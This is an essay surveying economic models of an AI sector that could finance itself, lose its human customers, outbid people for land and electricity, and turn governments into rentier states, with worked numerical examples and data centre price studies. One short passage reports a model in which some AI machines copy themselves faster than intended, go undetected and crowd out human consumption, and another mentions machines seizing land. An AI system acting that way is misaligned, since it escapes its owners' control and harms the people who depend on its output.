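In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation can finance its own continuation. Their model depends on "artificial labour", their term for AI that does a person's work but can be bought and accumulated like a machine. It earns an income, as a worker does, but the income goes to its owner.

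In their model, people save a fixed fraction of the income from each of three sources: ordinary capital, artificial labour and human labour. Automation needs a certain amount of investment each year to replace worn-out equipment and to let machines take over more tasks. Edhan and Hellman use the word "breakaway" for the point at which the owners' savings cover all of it:

s_K × Y_K + s_A × Y_A ≥ I

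Y_K is income from capital, Y_A is income from artificial labour, s_K and s_A are the fractions of each that are saved, and I is the required investment.

Suppose a country produces 100 a year. Capital earns 30, of which its owners save 40%, or 12. Artificial labour earns another 30, of which its owners save 50%, or 15. Together they save 27. If automation needs 25, it could continue even if workers, who earn the remaining 40, saved nothing. If the owners of artificial labour saved only 40%, the total would be 24, and automation would need at least 1 from workers' savings.

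Breakaway is different from full automation. In this example, people still earn 40% of all income. An economy could also be almost fully automated and still depend on workers' savings, if its owners spent most of what they earned.

The surplus can even grow while output shrinks. Suppose machines do half of all tasks and then take over another five percentage points, although they are less productive at them than people were. One choice of values for Edhan and Hellman's production function gives these results:

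| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 98 |
| Income from capital | 30 | 29.4 |
| Income from artificial labour | 30 | 32.8 |
| Income from human labour | 40 | 35.8 |
| Owners' savings | 27 | 28.2 |

The country is poorer, but income has shifted towards owners of artificial labour, who save half of it. The surplus grows as long as the required investment rises by less than about 1.2. Owners as a group also earn 62.2, up from 60, so they could favour a change that makes the country as a whole worse off.

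Edhan and Hellman don't explain why companies would make that change. They assume the required pace of automation instead of deriving it from what is profitable for each company. Breakaway might also be temporary. In the simplest version of the model, automating one more percentage point of tasks costs five times as much when machines already do 90% of them as when they do half. The surplus could therefore disappear near full automation unless the pace slowed.

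Breakaway also does not always reduce what people earn, since it means only that the owners no longer need workers' money. In the table, human income fell when AI took over new tasks, but adding AI capacity for tasks that machines already do can raise it, provided that AI is not too close a substitute for people. With the values used for the table, 10% more AI capacity would raise human income by a little under 1% and also increase the owners' savings.

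Automation could instead undermine its own financing. Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, describes an older model, *Robots Are Us* by Benzell and colleagues, in which young people save out of their wages and old people live on their savings. When software starts to last longer, programmers' pay rises at first because their code stays useful. Later, the accumulated code competes with new programmers, so wages fall, the young save less, and the stock of capital shrinks. In a simulation with a low saving rate, national income first rises by 7.8% and then ends up 4.2% below where it started, with 65% less capital. With a much higher saving rate, people are permanently better off.

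Which of these outcomes occurs depends on whether the people who receive the income from machines reinvest it. In *Robots Are Us*, much of it goes to retired people, who spend it. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, cite evidence that people who live mainly on income from capital currently save a larger fraction of their income than wage earners do. If that continued, a shift of income from workers to owners would make automation easier to finance.

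### Machines that build machines

Edhan and Hellman's condition is about money. There is also a technical question, which is whether machines could produce more machines without human work. Trammell and Korinek's simplest case is:

Y = A × K + B × L

K is the number of machines, A is the number of new machines one machine can build in a year, L is the number of people, and B is what one person produces. As in Restrepo's model, people can still add to output, but growth no longer depends on them.

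Even if machines can build more machines, their number grows only if their owners reinvest enough of the output. Suppose each machine can build half a machine a year, and a tenth of all machines wear out each year. Ignoring the small human contribution, the stock of machines grows by 10% a year if owners reinvest 40% of output, stays constant if they reinvest 20%, and shrinks if they reinvest less. A sector can also finance its own growth while still relying on human workers, as a car company does when it pays for expansion out of profits but still needs engineers. An AI sector could likewise reach breakaway long before its machines could build each other.

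A lack of finance would probably not hold back self-replicating machines for long if they also kept getting better at building machines. Trammell and Korinek show that returns on investment would then rise so fast that, under the usual assumptions about investors, saving could not fall quickly enough to stop growth from accelerating.

Self-replication also doesn't have to make people unnecessary. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines alone build machines, but consumer goods require both machines and people:

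C = M^α × L^(1−α)

C is consumption, M is the stock of machines used to make consumer goods, and people receive a constant share 1 − α of the income from making those goods. If α is 0.5 and the stock of machines grows by 10% a year, consumption and wages both grow by about 5% a year. The AI sector would be a complete enclave in how it reproduced itself, yet workers would gain from its growth because it would keep supplying them with equipment.

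This happy case is fragile, because labour's share would eventually fall to zero if machines were even slightly better substitutes for people in making consumer goods. Trammell and Korinek set the case aside for that reason. But it does show that the exclusion of people depends on whether robots can replace them in making what consumers want, as well as on whether robots can build robots.

### How a bubble could build an AI sector

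Owners who could afford to build a large AI sector might still choose not to. *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) studies an economy in which workers save nothing and AI depends on whether owners value AI capital highly enough to keep building it.

Caballero assumes that owners save more of their income as they get richer. A large AI sector makes them rich, their extra saving lowers interest rates, and low rates make a large AI sector worth maintaining. A small AI sector can also be stable, because owners are then less wealthy and require a higher return. If the economy starts with little AI and investors value capital accurately, the AI sector stays small.

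Overoptimism can get the economy out of this state. If investors expect too much from AI, share prices rise and companies build more. Investors gradually learn from disappointing returns, but each new data centre reduces the amount of optimism still needed. If the capital stock passes a certain threshold before the correction, the large AI sector survives the fall in share prices. Otherwise, the economy goes back to where it started.

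In Caballero's formula, the investors' error after t years is x / (1 + ht), where x is the initial error and h measures how fast they learn at first. If they start out expecting returns six percentage points too high, and h is 0.25, their error is still three points after four years and two points after eight. The AI sector would have those years to build enough capital, so a crash in its shares would not show that it was going away.

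Edhan and Hellman keep saving rates fixed and check whether this year's savings cover this year's needs. Caballero explains how an economy could get from a small AI sector to a large one. But in both models, shifting income to owners makes the AI sector easier to finance.

In Caballero's economy with a large AI sector, workers' wages are higher but their share of income is much lower. If workers started with 60% of income and AI came to do nine times as much work as people, their share would fall to 6%. But in Caballero's formulas, wages stay flat as long as companies can keep adding AI, and they start to rise again only when AI runs into a limit on something like data or electricity.

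### Whether the AI sector would run out of customers

A popular objection holds that automation would destroy its own market, because the workers it replaces are also the customers. Imas traces versions of this argument to the writers Martin Ford and Jaron Lanier, and illustrates it with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. The owners eat 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and want no more, while the workers spend all their wages on food.

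Somebody invents nets that catch fish by themselves. The fishermen switch to picking coconuts, fish becomes cheap, and the workers may well be better off. Then somebody invents a machine that picks coconuts. Now the workers earn nothing, so they buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 fish and coconuts a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

Imas also works out a version with numbers. In it, companies produce only what people buy, and total output is:

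Y = F / (1 − m)

If output is determined by spending, it equals F/(1 − m), where F is the amount that people spend regardless of their income and m is the fraction of each additional dollar of income that they spend. For example, if workers spend 90 cents of an additional dollar, owners spend 20 cents, and workers receive 60% of income, m is 0.62. With F at 38, output is 100. If AI then cuts the workers' share to 5%, m falls to 0.235. Cheaper goods raise F only slightly, to 40, because people can use only a limited quantity of goods. Output falls to about 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

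Preventing that fall would require F to double to about 76, or owners to spend 58 cents of each additional dollar. It is also unclear how people with almost no income would pay for their part of F. They would have to use up their savings or rely on public support.

Companies would have little reason to keep their workers just to prevent such a collapse. A bakery that replaces its staff saves all their wages and loses only the sales of the few loaves they used to buy. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) summarises a model by Falk and Tsoukalas in which competing companies automate too much for a similar reason, even though this lowers consumer demand.

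The usual reply is that workers' spending is only one kind of demand. Owners also buy things, and their savings can fund the production of new machines. The first version of Imas's model leaves this investment out. When Imas adds it, investment has to rise from 15% of output before AI to more than half to keep output at 100. Imas considers this unrealistic unless there are many more profitable projects to invest in.

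Self-replicating machines could provide those projects. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest case, each additional machine can build the same number of new machines, however many already exist. So the technology that took away workers' incomes could also give the owners somewhere to invest. A severe shortage of demand seems more likely if AI can replace most workers but some obstacle limits the expansion of its own factories.

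The reply fails if owners don't want to consume more or build more. Interest rates would normally fall until borrowing and building became attractive, but they can't fall far below zero, because people would rather hold cash. If owners want to save more than companies want to invest even at the lowest possible rate, companies sell less and cut production, which makes new factories even less attractive. In Imas's example with investment, output ends up at about 37.

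Imas doubts that AI will make the economy shrink, because labour's share of income would have to fall very far, people have always found new things to want, and governments would probably step in first. Weak demand could still slow growth. This seems reasonable. The island example is misleading in one respect, because its owners can buy only fish and coconuts, while real owners could buy space travel or treatments to extend their lives.

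People who hope that the AI sector will need them as customers have reason to worry, because owners' spending could replace theirs. If owners spent more on spacecraft as workers spent less on groceries, output could keep growing while production moved away from what most people buy. Fear of a slump might lead owners to support payments to everyone else, but only if their own spending and investment were too low to prevent one.

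An AI sector that supplies its own demand could leave even its owners with nothing. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a 2023 model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can make either consumer goods or copies of itself. Some machines copy themselves faster than they are supposed to, and nobody can reliably tell them apart from the others. They spread until all economic activity consists of AI producing AI and human consumption falls to zero, an outcome the owners never choose. This result depends on the strong assumption that people never learn to recognise the faulty machines.

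### Buying from an AI that doesn't buy back

People who buy from an AI sector can continue only if the money somehow comes back to them. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, model this circulation of money. In their basic version there are two agents, who could be a person, A, and an AI, B. In every period, A spends a fraction p of its money on B's products and the rest on things it makes for itself. B spends a fraction q of its money on A's products. After many periods, their shares of the money are:

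W(A) = q / (p + q) and W(B) = p / (p + q)

Each dollar gives A a value of a when A spends it on its own production and b when A spends it on B's. Each dollar gives B a value of d from its own production and c from A's. The value that each gets per period is then:

V(A) = q × [pb + (1 − p)a] / (p + q)

V(B) = p × [qc + (1 − q)d] / (p + q)

Each side gets better products by buying more from the other, but ends up with less money in the long run. If both spend everything on each other's products, each holds half the money. If B still spends everything on A's products but A buys almost nothing from B, A ends up with nearly all of it. So A is willing to spend everything on B's products only if half the money spent on them buys at least as much value as all the money spent on its own, which requires b to be at least 2a. In the same way, c must be at least 2d. Cai and colleagues show that if either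 condition fails, the only equilibrium is no trade, where an equilibrium is a situation in which neither side can gain by changing only its own spending.

Suppose a dollar gives the person a value of 1 at home and 10 from the AI, and gives the AI a value of 5 at home and 6 from the person. If each starts with half the money, this is what they get per period:

| | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Neither buys from the other | 0.5 | 2.5 |
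| Each spends everything on the other | 5 | 3 |
| The person spends everything on the AI, which buys almost nothing back | Almost 0 | Almost 5 |

Full trade is better for both the AI and the person than no trade. But once the person is buying, the AI does best by buying almost nothing back and collecting the money. That would leave the person with nothing, so the person is better off not buying from the AI in the first place. Trade could last only if the AI got a value of at least 10 from each dollar it spent on the person. Even then, trade might never start, since neither side gains by being the only one who buys, which means no trade always remains an equilibrium.

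Cai and colleagues also consider a case with two powerful AIs and two people, where every buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI than from either person. In every equilibrium, the AIs and the people don't trade with each other. The AIs have no reason to buy from people, and people don't buy from the AIs because the money would never come back to them. The "useless" in the paper's title refers to this result. An enclave forms without anyone closing a border, and people get no benefit from the AIs' abilities.

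The result depends heavily on fixed prices. In the example, the AI gets a value of 6 per dollar spent on the person's work. If the person halved the price, the AI would get 12, more than the required 10, and trade would become possible. Comparative advantage works through price changes like this one, although the price that allows trade might be too low to live on.

The model also has so few agents that each one's spending affects the whole system. An example by Yang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier paper, helps show why this matters. A person can buy something worth 100 from an AI that will never spend the money on people, or something worth 5 from a neighbour who will spend the money on the person's own work in the next period. If the person values each period's benefits 1% less than the previous period's, getting 5 every second period is worth about 251 in total,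 so buying from the neighbour is the better choice.

If the money had to pass through 1,000 people before it returned, the first purchase would still be worth 5, but the later ones would come so late that they would add almost nothing, so the same person would buy from the AI. If everyone did this, money would drain out of the community, even if its members would have been better off buying from each other.

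In a large economy, people may not separate from the AI sector in the way Cai and colleagues predict. They might keep buying from it until they ran short of money, unless its owners spent the money on something people could sell. A shortage of money alone need not stop people from trading with each other, because they could let prices fall or issue a local currency. Cai and colleagues hold the total amount of money constant and leave changes in it for later work.

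### Permeable and sealed markets

*Virtual Agent Economies* considers separate currencies for a different purpose, as part of a tight boundary that could protect people from a crash in a market of AI agents. Agents in a permeable market use ordinary money and deal with ordinary businesses, while those in a sealed market trade only with each other. A completely sealed market would be useless to people, so the practical choice is how permeable to make it.

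The main reason to seal a market on purpose is that AI agents can act so quickly. Automated trading is thought to have caused the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices. AI agents could make thousands of decisions before a person noticed that something was wrong. If they traded in their own currency, and people supervised its exchange for ordinary money, a crash among the agents might do less damage elsewhere. For riskier uses, developers could also test agents in a sealed market before letting them deal with the public.

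This protection would work best while the agents' market was small. *Virtual Agent Economies* notes that isolation depends partly on the share of economic activity that passes through the market. If AI agents came to handle most production and trade, people would depend on that market for most goods, and a boundary around it could do little to protect them from a crash inside it.

Permeability doesn't guarantee that people benefit, either, because someone fully connected to the AI economy can still lose out to people with better AI assistants. In early studies of assistants negotiating for people, more capable assistants got better deals for their users. Suppose two people want the same hotel room, and one person's assistant gives it up in return for a payment. Both people could come out ahead if their assistants are equally good, but if one assistant is much better, its user might gain a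 little more from every such deal, thousands of times a year.

*Virtual Agent Economies* predicts that a large and permeable market will emerge by accident unless somebody intervenes. A boundary designed to stop a crash also need not stop people's income, since an exchange could delay sudden large withdrawals but let regular payments to people through. However, no currency rule would separate the two economies physically. The agents would still run on computers that need land and electricity, so they could make both more expensive for people who never traded with them.

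## Competition between machines and people for land and energy

People whom the AI sector neither hired nor bought from could still work for one another. Farmers could feed the teachers who teach their children. If people could still do everything they do today, exclusion would leave them no poorer than they are now, however rich the AI sector's owners became. Any trade with the sector, based on comparative advantage for example, would be an additional gain. This autarky argument (autarky means living without trade) is the strongest reassurance available because it doesn't depend on anyone's generosity.

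It does assume that people keep five things:

- land to live on and grow food on
- energy at a price they can afford
- tools, many of which belong to employers and need spare parts from large companies
- skills, which could fade if AI did the work for a generation
- markets, meaning enough people who buy from each other to support specialists such as surgeons.

The argument that people excluded from AI-driven growth could sustain their own economy is weakest if the AI sector needs the same land and energy they do. They could rebuild tools, skills and markets, perhaps over decades, but they can't make more land, and new energy supplies take time to build.

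### Korinek's model of people and machines

Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, imagines an observer from another galaxy who sees people and machines interacting on Earth and can't tell which are in charge. Economists normally treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects in which people invest. Korinek treats both as "entities" that absorb output, supply work and multiply. People absorb food and housing, while machines absorb electricity and spare parts. The number of each kind changes according to how much it absorbs:

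N′ = G(x) × N

N is the number of people or machines now, x is the amount each one uses, and N′ is the number in the next period. At the subsistence level of x, G equals 1 and the number stays constant. This applies to machines whether or not they are conscious or want anything.

Total output is:

Y = F(A_h × L_h, A_m × L_m, T)

L_h and L_m are the work of people and machines, A_h and A_m are their productivity, and T is an irreproducible factor such as land or energy, which no amount of work can increase. The market-clearing condition is that people and machines together absorb everything:

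X_h + X_m = Y

This condition can hold even if X_h is zero. Machines could do all the work and use all the output, in the form of electricity, repairs and new machines. Korinek therefore concludes that an economy does not need people to provide demand and that a machine-only economy is possible.

The "absorption frontier" is the set of all combinations of people and machines that an economy can sustain. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, gives a simple version in which machines can replace people completely:

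Y = T^α × (A_h × L_h + A_m × L_m)^(1−α)

Suppose a country has 100 plots of land, α is 0.5, and a machine does the same work as a person. One worker on one plot produces 20 units of output a day. A person needs 4 units a day to live, and a machine needs 0.5 for upkeep. The country could then sustain any of these populations, among others:

| People | Machines |
|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0 |
| About 5,700 | About 34,300 |
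| 0 | 160,000 |

Machines more than double the number of people the land can support, as long as people receive everything beyond the machines' upkeep. If upkeep took more than 2 units a day, machines would use up more than they added, and the land would support the most people with no machines.

An economy's position on the frontier depends on who owns the land. People own all of it in the second row, and machines own all of it in the third. Machines could acquire land by being more productive or more patient than people, or they could seize it. Most families today live well above subsistence and choose how many children to have, so the frontier is better read as a measure of the resources left for people than as a forecast of population.

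### How rents could push people below subsistence

Now suppose only 100 people live in this country, and machines start to multiply. In a competitive market, half of all output goes to workers, human or machine, and half goes to landowners as rent.

| Machines | Machines' total earnings per day | Daily rent of a plot | Income of a person without land | Income of a person who owns one plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
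| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 300 | 1,500 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 2,400 | 4,800 | 50 | 2 | 52 |
| 9,900 | 9,900 | 100 | 1 | 101 |

The rent on land rises with the AI sector's income because the amount of land stays fixed as people add machines. Landowners become rich, but people without land fall below the 4 units they need once there are more than 525 machines.

People without land can't earn more than the wage by working for themselves. When a plot rents for 50 a day, the best a self-employed person can do is rent a twenty-fifth of one, produce 4 units on it and pay 2 in rent. That leaves 2, the same as the wage. A landowner could ignore the machines and still produce 20 units a day. So the autarky argument works only for people who own enough land. It makes no difference to tenants whether machines or rich people receive the rent.

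Korinek shows that if machines keep becoming more productive, human wages and population eventually fall towards zero unless one of three conditions holds: people own everything, including the machines; machines have no use for the resources that go into what people consume; or human work remains essential for something machines need. AGI would by definition rule out the third. The first might not protect everyone, because Korinek treats humanity as a single group. It would be met in a country where a few families owned all the land and machines, even though everyone else could starve.

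Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, compares people to horses, which worked alongside humans for centuries until tractors made them useless on farms. The comparison leaves out an important difference, since people, unlike horses, can own land. Korinek also estimates that machines absorbed 18% of US output in 2018, compared with 68% for human consumption. But the 18% is total investment, which includes new houses and the ovens used to bake people's bread, so it is a poor measure of how much machines absorb at people's expense.

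### Three remedies

Korinek proposes three ways to protect people from this competition, one of which is a regular subsistence income. In the third row of the table, if none of the 100 people owned land, raising each of them from 2 units a day to 4 would take 200 units a day, or 4% of total rent. The payment would have to keep up with the price of housing and other things that need scarce land.

Another is a human "reservation", in which people hold restricted property rights to some of the scarce resources. If everyone had a plot they couldn't sell, they could live on it or rent it out. Without the restriction, someone who sold a plot and spent the money would end up with the income of a person without land. But the restriction would also prevent people from selling up to move or start a business. The equivalent for energy would be a permanent right to a certain amount each year. Both versions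 assume that the AI sector's owners, or the machines themselves, respect the rights.

The third remedy is to steer technological progress, with care because some advances could lower wages. In the example, machines multiply until each earns only its upkeep. If engineers halved that upkeep, the final wage of people without land would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. A safer goal would be technology that reduces the land needed to feed and house a person.

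### What gold mines did to farmland in Ghana

Mines have taken land from farmers. In Ghana the state can license mining on land that people already farm, and researchers have documented displacement. Mines can also harm farms well beyond the land they occupy. Aragón and Rud, in *Polluting Industries and Agricultural Productivity*, used surveys of 1,627 farmers from 1997 and 2005. Between those years, the total amount of gold mined since 1988 almost tripled, and the output that farms within 20 kilometres of a mine got from the same land and labour fell by almost 40% relative to farms farther away.

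Excluding farms within five kilometres of a mine barely changed the main estimate, so displacement can't explain most of the loss. Farms near sites where mines had not yet opened showed no such decline. Aragón and Rud consider air pollution the most plausible cause because satellites detected more nitrogen dioxide near the mines. But they had satellite data only for 2005 and couldn't measure damage to soil or crops.

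The increase in mining was associated with a rise in poverty of almost 18 percentage points near the mines relative to other areas. Rural households that didn't farm became poorer too, perhaps because their customers were farmers. Unlike Yanacocha in Peru, these mines hired and bought little locally, so they brought in little extra income to offset the damage.

This mechanism differs from Korinek's. Farmers near the mines kept their land, but it produced less. The land did not become more expensive, so nobody outbid them for it. Pollution limits or compensation might have helped them, but a ban on selling land would not have. By a rough calculation, farming households lost 97 million dollars a year, while the state's mining revenue in 2005 was only 75 million, so giving them all of that revenue would not have covered their losses.

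### Data centres and household electricity prices

Electricity is a better test of whether people lose by being outbid. American data centres used about 4.5% of the country's electricity in 2024, more than twice as much as five years earlier, according to Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*

New demand for electricity can raise or lower household prices. Grid operators use the cheapest available power stations first, so extra demand brings in more expensive ones and raises the wholesale price. But bills also cover the fixed cost of power lines and other equipment, which a new customer can help pay. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of 100 million dollars and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, which it buys at 5 cents each, so the retail price is 15 cents. A data centre then adds 20% to demand and raises the purchase price to 6 cents. The retail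 price falls to about 14.3 cents, because the fixed costs are spread over more electricity. If the data centre also required 30 million dollars of new lines that all customers had to pay for, the retail price would rise to about 16.8 cents.

Studies of the years up to 2024 disagree about whether data centres raised or lowered household electricity prices. Watten and colleagues estimate that data centres reduced prices for the average household customer by about 6% between 2019 and 2024. They used the length of highway in each state under a 1947 plan to predict where data centres would grow, but this is a fairly weak predictor, and highways could affect electricity prices in other ways. Researchers at MIT found that data centres raised household prices by 2.1%, as reported in EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). They used data from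 individual utilities, which can show local increases that a state average would not show.

A third estimate, which includes 2025, is also small. Nordqvist (2026), in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, describes a study of 42 utilities by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania. New data centres added 0.17 cents per kilowatt-hour to household prices, or about 4% of the total increase since 2020. A household that used 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $1.70 more each month. The increase per kilowatt-hour was about three times as large for industrial customers.

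The pressure now seems to be growing. American retail electricity prices rose 2.5% more than inflation in 2025, according to *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* (Storrow, 2026). *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a review from Columbia University, attributes this to a range of regional factors, not only rising demand. Tuvel (2026) answers the question in the title of *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?* with "mostly not yet".

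The effect is clearer in wholesale electricity markets. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) estimate in *Processing Power* that data centres had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationally by 2025 and by 15% in northern Virginia, and they expect the national figure to reach 12.3% by 2028. Roughly half the extra money paid to power producers goes to plants that would have been running anyway. This income is a rent, much like the rising rent on the plots in Korinek's model, and people who own no power plants help pay it.

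Forecasts for places with many planned data centres are higher. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models 371 projects announced in Texas, which would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, the projects raised household costs by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 16 dollars a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Developers may never build many of these projects, so costs may rise by less.

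The burden also depends on how utilities divide costs among customers. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025) explains how utilities can offer technology companies discounts and recover the cost from other customers. In the MIT study, prices rose by 5.6% at investor-owned utilities but didn't rise at cooperatives. Several technology companies have promised to protect households from these costs, but the promises alone don't show what will happen to bills.

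Even if the Texas forecast came true, it would be far from pushing people below subsistence. Electricity accounts for only about 1.3% of American consumer spending, according to Kay, Kilian and Taylor in *Data center boom expected to raise electricity component of PCE inflation*. If its price doubled and people used the same amount, the average household would need to spend about 1.3% more, though the increase would strain poor households more. The clearest case of competition so far involves an employer, an aluminium smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, that closed as power prices rose and whose owner sold the site to a data centre developer (Higdon 2026). Such closures matter because people who hoped to keep producing for one another would also need aluminium.

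### How far new supply would help

In the short run, new power stations can greatly reduce the effect of data centres on household costs. When Zhou and colleagues allowed for new gas plants near the Texas data centres, the increase in those costs fell from 1.64 to 0.92 cents. Kay and colleagues find that slow growth in wind and solar power could nearly double the effect of data centres on inflation, and expect that effect to grow sharply after 2030 without large investments in gas or nuclear power. Higdon suggests that governments require data centre companies to supply more power than they use and share it with nearby factories. At present, then, the constraint is mostly the time it takes to build power stations and lines, not a physical shortage of energy.

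If machines could multiply without limit, supply would have to keep growing as fast as their number to keep wages up. In the example, doubling the land would raise the pay of people without land by 41% if the number of machines stayed the same. But machines would then earn more than their upkeep, so their number would grow until pay fell back to 0.5.

Energy use could keep growing for a long time, because the sunlight reaching the Earth carries several thousand times as much energy as people use. Fast exponential growth could still use it up within decades. An AI sector that started out using as much energy as humanity does now, and grew by 30% a year, would need 5,000 times as much after about 33 years. It could delay conflict with people by building in deserts or in space, where it would compete less for the land they live on.

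Growth would also reduce the share of total energy needed to maintain people's current supply. If the AI sector used 100 times as much energy as people use today, that supply would be only about 1% of the total. In a market, people would keep it only if they had a legal right to it or enough income to buy it.

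## How governments behave when revenue does not depend on citizens' work

Governments decide who has a legal right to land and energy, and they can tax the AI sector and give people an income. It isn't obvious that they would use these powers to help citizens who no longer worked or paid much tax. Oil-rich countries offer the closest evidence, because several of their governments get most of their money from an industry that employs very few citizens.

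Researchers use "resource curse" for several problems that seem to follow resource wealth, such as slow growth, civil war and dictatorship. The claim about dictatorship matters most for AI, because people with no say in government can't easily insist on a share of its money.

### The theory of the rentier state

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents, such as oil income, rather than from taxing its people's work. The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term roughly this meaning in a 1970 study of Iran, though he counted only rents from foreigners. In 1987 Hazem Beblawi added that the government receives the rents directly, and that only a few people help produce them while everyone else distributes or spends them. An enclave whose profits went to the treasury would fit this description.

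The political scientist Terry Karl argued in *The Paradox of Plenty* (1997) that oil money also shapes the state. Oil-funded governments tend to solve problems by spending, and they never learn to collect taxes or bargain with taxpayers. They then find it hard to change course when the oil price falls.

The theory works as a chain:

1. Rents replace taxes, so the government can pay its bills whether or not its citizens earn anything.
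2. People who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in government, and they can't put pressure on it by refusing to pay.
3. The government uses the money to buy off possible opponents, or to pay for police and soldiers who suppress them.
4. It gains little from educating people, since a more skilled population would hardly increase its revenue.

The idea that taxation leads to representation comes from European history, where kings who wanted more money had to bargain with the people who would pay it. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, cites similar cases from the Middle East. Oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the local merchants, and Jordan's government faced stronger demands for representation in the 1980s after foreign aid fell. But Ross also cites John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxes in the region had ever led to pressure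 for democracy, although heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside.

Much of an AI sector's income might come from domestic customers, so Mahdavy's definition would not cover it. The chain could still operate, because it depends only on the government not needing its citizens' taxes.

### The evidence on oil and democracy

Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10 for democracy and asked whether resource exports predicted the score five years later. In simplified form, his result is:

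D = −0.035 × O − 0.046 × M + controls

D is the democracy score, O is fuel exports as a percentage of GDP, and M is the same percentage for other minerals. The controls include average income, the Muslim share of the population and the country's earlier democracy score. Fuel exports equalled about 45% of GDP in Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, and that much reliance on oil would lower a country's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm goods had no such effect, which fits the theory because farms employ many people and bring governments little rent.

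The effect was much larger in poor countries. Ross estimated that a new oil field exporting 10 billion dollars' worth of oil a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if income per person had been 800 dollars, but by only 0.16 points if it had been 8,000.

Ross also tested which mechanisms might explain the effect of oil. When he controlled for the share of government revenue from taxes on people and companies, the estimated effect shrank by 17%. Government spending accounted for 7% of the effect and military spending for 6%. These tests are crude, and they leave most of the effect unexplained.

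Ross's article already contained reasons to doubt its finding. The estimated effect of oil on democracy fell by about 60% when Ross allowed for the possibility that the Arabian Peninsula and sub-Saharan Africa were less democratic for other reasons. He also reported in a footnote that the effect was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) mainly compare each country with itself over time. Comparing different countries can mislead, because a badly run country may have few industries besides oil and so look dependent on it, even though the bad government came first. Culture and geography could also explain both a country's dependence and its politics, but they hardly change, so they can't explain why it becomes more or less democratic as its oil income rises and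 falls. Haber and Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to plot resource income against democracy in 53 countries that relied on resources. More income went with less democracy in only eight of them and with more democracy in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Their regressions, which covered up to 163 countries, found no harmful effect either.

Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*, using the same data, that a country's own history can't show what would have happened without oil. Suppose an oil state's democracy score rises from 20 to 30 out of 100, while the scores of similar countries without oil rise from 20 to 60. The oil state has made progress, but the comparison suggests that oil held it back by 30 points. Something like this happened after the late 1970s, when democracy spread in both groups but much further in the countries without oil.

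They also argued that most of the two centuries of data were irrelevant. No country produced 100 dollars' worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Then governments nationalised their oil industries or forced the companies to accept new terms. By one estimate, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often as countries with it.

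Andersen and Ross's reply is convincing about the change after 1980, but less convincing about its size and cause. If the change is dated to 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by an estimated one point out of 100 over five years. If it is dated to 1984, the estimate is 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross think both figures are too low because they include democracies, which oil seems not to affect. They acknowledge that they can't prove nationalisation caused the change.

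In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner (2021) instead trace the apparent global curse to a set of historical events in the Middle East and North Africa. Latin America also fits the theory badly. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* describes research in which Thad Dunning found that dictatorships in the region were more likely to become democratic if they had oil.

Studies of new discoveries avoid part of the problem, because finding a giant field is partly luck. *Resource discoveries and the political survival of dictators* (2024) estimates that a giant oil or gas discovery reduces an autocrat's risk of losing power by 30–50%. *Resource curse or resource blessing*, from the University of Sussex, covers 1,255 leaders in 158 countries from 1950 to 2010. It finds that oil discoveries made leaders more secure in office only where democracy was weak, while discoveries of other minerals did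 so everywhere. Both studies measure how long leaders last, which isn't quite the same as how long dictatorships last, because a coup can replace one autocrat with another.

Guyana is a recent test of the resource curse. ExxonMobil found oil off its coast in 2015, and oil revenue more than quadrupled the national budget between 2020 and 2025. In 2020 the governing party lost an election and refused to concede for five months. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, chose Guyana because the curse ought to appear there if anywhere, but they attribute the crisis to winner-take-all politics in an ethnically divided country rather than to oil. A president had already suspended parliament in 2014 to avoid a no-confidence vote, and parties had fought over election results for decades. Their argument about the 2020 crisis is strong, since oil production had barely begun, but it is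 too early to know how a decade of oil money will affect Guyana's politics.

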